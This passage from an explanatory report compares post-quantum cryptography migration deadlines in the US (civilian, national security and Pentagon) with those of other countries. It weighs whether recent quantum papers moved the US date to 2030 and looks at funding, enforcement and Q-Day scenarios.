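The order and the OMB memorandum exclude national security systems, which follow a separate NSA timetable called Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The dates below come from *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a guide on PostQuantum.com, and from Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*.

| Date | Requirement for national security systems |
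|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 2030 | Software signing and traditional network equipment use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms |
| 2033 | Web and cloud services, operating systems, large certificate systems and specialised devices do the same |
| 2035 | Every system resists quantum attacks |

A router the navy buys in February 2027 has to support the NSA's post-quantum algorithms. One bought in December 2026 might not support them, and it could still be in use in 2030. The NSA warned on 2 December that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

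The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, published its own strategy on 23 June. All its systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or leave service, and must use it by the end of 2031 unless another schedule applies. The strategy is stricter than the civilian order in two ways. A product with post-quantum encryption but old signature algorithms does not count as post-quantum, and a migration is complete only when the old algorithms are gone. For the military, the second rule settles the question Cloudflare raised about what "transition" means in the civilian order.

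The 2030 deadline in an earlier Pentagon memorandum, from November 2025, applies to systems that set up connections with symmetric keys shared in advance. Mondaq's summary can give the impression that the military is abandoning symmetric encryption altogether, but the NSA still approves AES-256 for encrypting the data itself.

### Deadlines in other countries

All the dates in this table are older than the two papers.

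| Place | What is due | Who it applies to | Status | Set in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Inventory and first plan by 2028, highest-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 | Mainly large organisations and critical infrastructure | Advice | March 2025 |
| European Union | National plans started by the end of 2026, high-risk uses finished by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 | Member states | Advice | June 2025 |
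| Australia | Plan by the end of 2026, work started on critical systems by the end of 2028, everything by the end of 2030 | Federal government bodies, with the same advice to others | Government security rules | December 2024 for the final date |
| Canada | Plans by April 2026, high-priority systems by the end of 2031, the rest by the end of 2035 | Federal departments | Government policy | June 2025 |
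| Japan | Migration by 2035 | Government bodies | Government goal | November 2025 |
| South Korea | Migration by 2035 | National cryptographic systems | National plan | July 2023 |
| China | No completion date, but a call for new algorithms | Commercial cryptography | Standards programme | February 2025 |

None of these dates is backed by a law that fines ordinary companies for missing it. The Australian and Canadian dates matter inside government because departments have to follow central security policy. Regulators can also press companies to follow government advice, as the Bank of England has done. The official British date for priority systems was still 2031 in early December 2026.

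Some governments plan to finish later than Coker suggested in October, when Coker wrote that Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain had milestones between 2028 and 2030 for making critical government systems quantum-safe. British organisations only need to have found their old cryptography and made a plan by 2028. Canada's 2025 roadmap allowed until the end of 2031 for high-priority systems, and the goal Japan's government announced in 2025 was later than 2030.

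### Did the papers change government policy?

Neither the order nor the OMB memorandum mentions either paper, but a connection is plausible because President Trump signed the order about twelve weeks after the papers appeared and Google had told the US government about its result. The White House text refers in general terms to the arrival of large quantum computers and to adversaries who may be collecting data now. Vought writes that no CRQC is "yet known to exist" but that "steady advancements" may produce one in the coming decade. Those advancements could include the papers, but he could equally have written the same thing a year earlier.

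There is better evidence that the 2030 date came from earlier government plans. NIST's draft had proposed 2030 for deprecating RSA-2048, the Pentagon memorandum of November 2025 already used the end of 2030 as a deadline, and Australia had chosen 2030 for the whole transition. In his memorandum, Vought also repeats the Biden goal almost word for word but changes the date, asking agencies to mitigate "as much quantum risk as feasible by December 31, 2030".

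OMB probably wrote its instructions alongside the order, as HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* infers from the two-day gap between them. An inconsistency in the memorandum also hints at an earlier version. The main text sets out five phases, but in an appendix OMB asks agencies for the milestones of "all three migration phases". Neither clue shows whether the drafting began before the end of March.

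The US order's priorities don't suggest that the papers influenced it either. Google and Cloudflare responded to the prospect of an early Q-Day by giving signatures more weight, whereas the order schedules signatures a year after key exchange. NIST's final report looks more like a response to the papers, since it ends the favourable treatment of P-256 just after Google had shown how much less computing it might take to break. But Gardiner had suggested a similar change sixteen months before the papers, and Moody and colleagues describe their report as supporting the order and the memorandum.

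Some official forecasts hardly changed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Quantum Computing*. The report still cites experts who expect a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) in 10 to 20 years, and includes a chart of predictions from December 2024.

The papers most likely helped officials defend a date already under discussion, and they may have hurried the signing. Public evidence does not support the claim that they caused the move from 2035 to 2030.

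The United States is also trying to develop powerful quantum computers sooner. The president signed an order to promote quantum technology on the same day as the cryptography order. Under the quantum technology order, the Department of Energy launched an effort to deploy a quantum computer for scientific discovery by 2028. That computer would not need to be able to break cryptographic keys, but some of the same engineering would help to build one that can.

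### Money, staff and enforcement

The June order provides no money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to fund the work. In 2024 the Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that the civilian migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The new deadlines move much of that spending into the first half of the period. The administration hopes to save money by having agencies buy tools together and upgrade cryptography when they replace equipment anyway. Waiting for replacement works for a server due to be replaced in 2029, but not for one the agency bought last year and expected to keep until 2033.

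Many agencies were also poorly prepared. GAO examined 24 large ones and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it looked for. It attributed this partly to a lack of cryptography experts, processes for making inventories and estimating costs, and plans for testing. It made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed with their recommendations, two agreed in part, seven took no position, and one disputed three of its four.

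GAO's findings date from a confidential report of September 2025, before the order, so some agencies may have caught up. The findings still cast doubt on OMB's claim in its memorandum that agencies have "already identified" the old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, since an agency without a reliable inventory is very unlikely to have done so. OMB recommends automated tools to fill gaps in the inventories.

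Product testing also slows the transition. Agencies generally need cryptographic products that have passed the FIPS 140 tests, and PostQuantum.com's guide puts the wait at around 18 months or longer. At that pace, a manufacturer would have to submit a product by the end of June 2029 to have it approved by the end of 2030, which would leave agencies no time to install it. The order requires NIST to speed up the testing, and the revised process is due by 19 December.

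Neither the order nor the memorandum sets a penalty for a civilian agency that misses its deadline. OMB will assess progress, and it can press agencies when it reviews their budgets. A later president could revoke the order, and the next one takes office in January 2029, almost two years before the first migration deadline. The 2022 law would remain in force, but it requires agencies to plan and report on the migration without setting a date for finishing it.

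Enforcement is stronger for national security systems, because on 12 June the president gave the Committee on National Security Systems power to issue binding directives to every agency that runs such a system. Contractors may feel the most pressure, because a company that fails to meet the final rule could lose its government business.

### Countries that choose different algorithms

A company that works in several countries may have to satisfy several sets of rules. South Korea ran its own competition and in January 2025 selected four algorithms, two for key exchange and two for signatures. China's programme may produce another set. Germany already recommends key exchanges that are not NIST standards.

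Rules for signatures differ even within the US government. A civilian agency may use SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme, but CNSA 2.0, which covers national security systems, leaves it out. Those systems can use the older hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS to sign firmware but rely on ML-DSA for most other signatures.

A manufacturer that sells the same network router in the United States, South Korea and China would have to build, test and maintain three versions of the cryptography if each government required its own algorithms. A small device might not have room for all three. Two offices in different countries might also have no algorithm that both were allowed to use, and might therefore keep the old one for longer.

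The June order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt US post-quantum standards. The technical case for this is reasonable, since NIST ran an open international competition and researchers at European institutions did much of the work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But a government that distrusts the NSA may still want algorithms chosen at home. Some variety is also useful, because a flaw in one design would not affect everyone at once. Crypto-agility makes it easier to support several algorithms, though each one still needs testing and maintenance.

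### If Q-Day comes at the end of 2030

| Deadline | Distance from Q-Day at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| New US national security purchases (January 2027) | 4 years early |
| Key exchange on priority US civilian systems | No margin |
| US contractors, under the planned rule | No margin |
| High-risk uses in the EU | No margin |
| All Australian government systems | No margin |
| Signatures on priority US civilian systems | 1 year late |
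| High-priority systems in Canada | 1 year late |
| Highest-priority systems in Britain | Up to 1 year late |
| The last categories in CNSA 2.0 (2033) | Up to 3 years late |
| Remaining civilian systems in the US, and final dates in Britain, Canada and the EU | Up to 5 years late |

Only the American purchasing rule leaves much time to spare, and it doesn't cover equipment already in service. The other early deadlines, such as Britain's for 2028, are for plans and inventories, which don't protect data by themselves.

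An agency that meets the key-exchange deadline on its last day will also have exposed four more years of traffic to later decryption. Meeting the signature deadline may not fully protect an agency either. NIST will only deprecate the old algorithms after 2030, so a civilian agency could add ML-DSA by the end of 2031 and still accept RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, including forged ones, until the end of 2035. The Pentagon closes this gap by requiring the removal of the old algorithms, but only for its own systems.

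A Q-Day in 2033, the central date in Project Eleven's model, would come two or three years after the deadlines for priority American systems but before the final deadlines in Britain, Canada and the EU. Of the governments compared, only Australia plans to finish everything by the end of 2030. If a CRQC arrived then, a delay of even a few months would leave Australia's migration unfinished.
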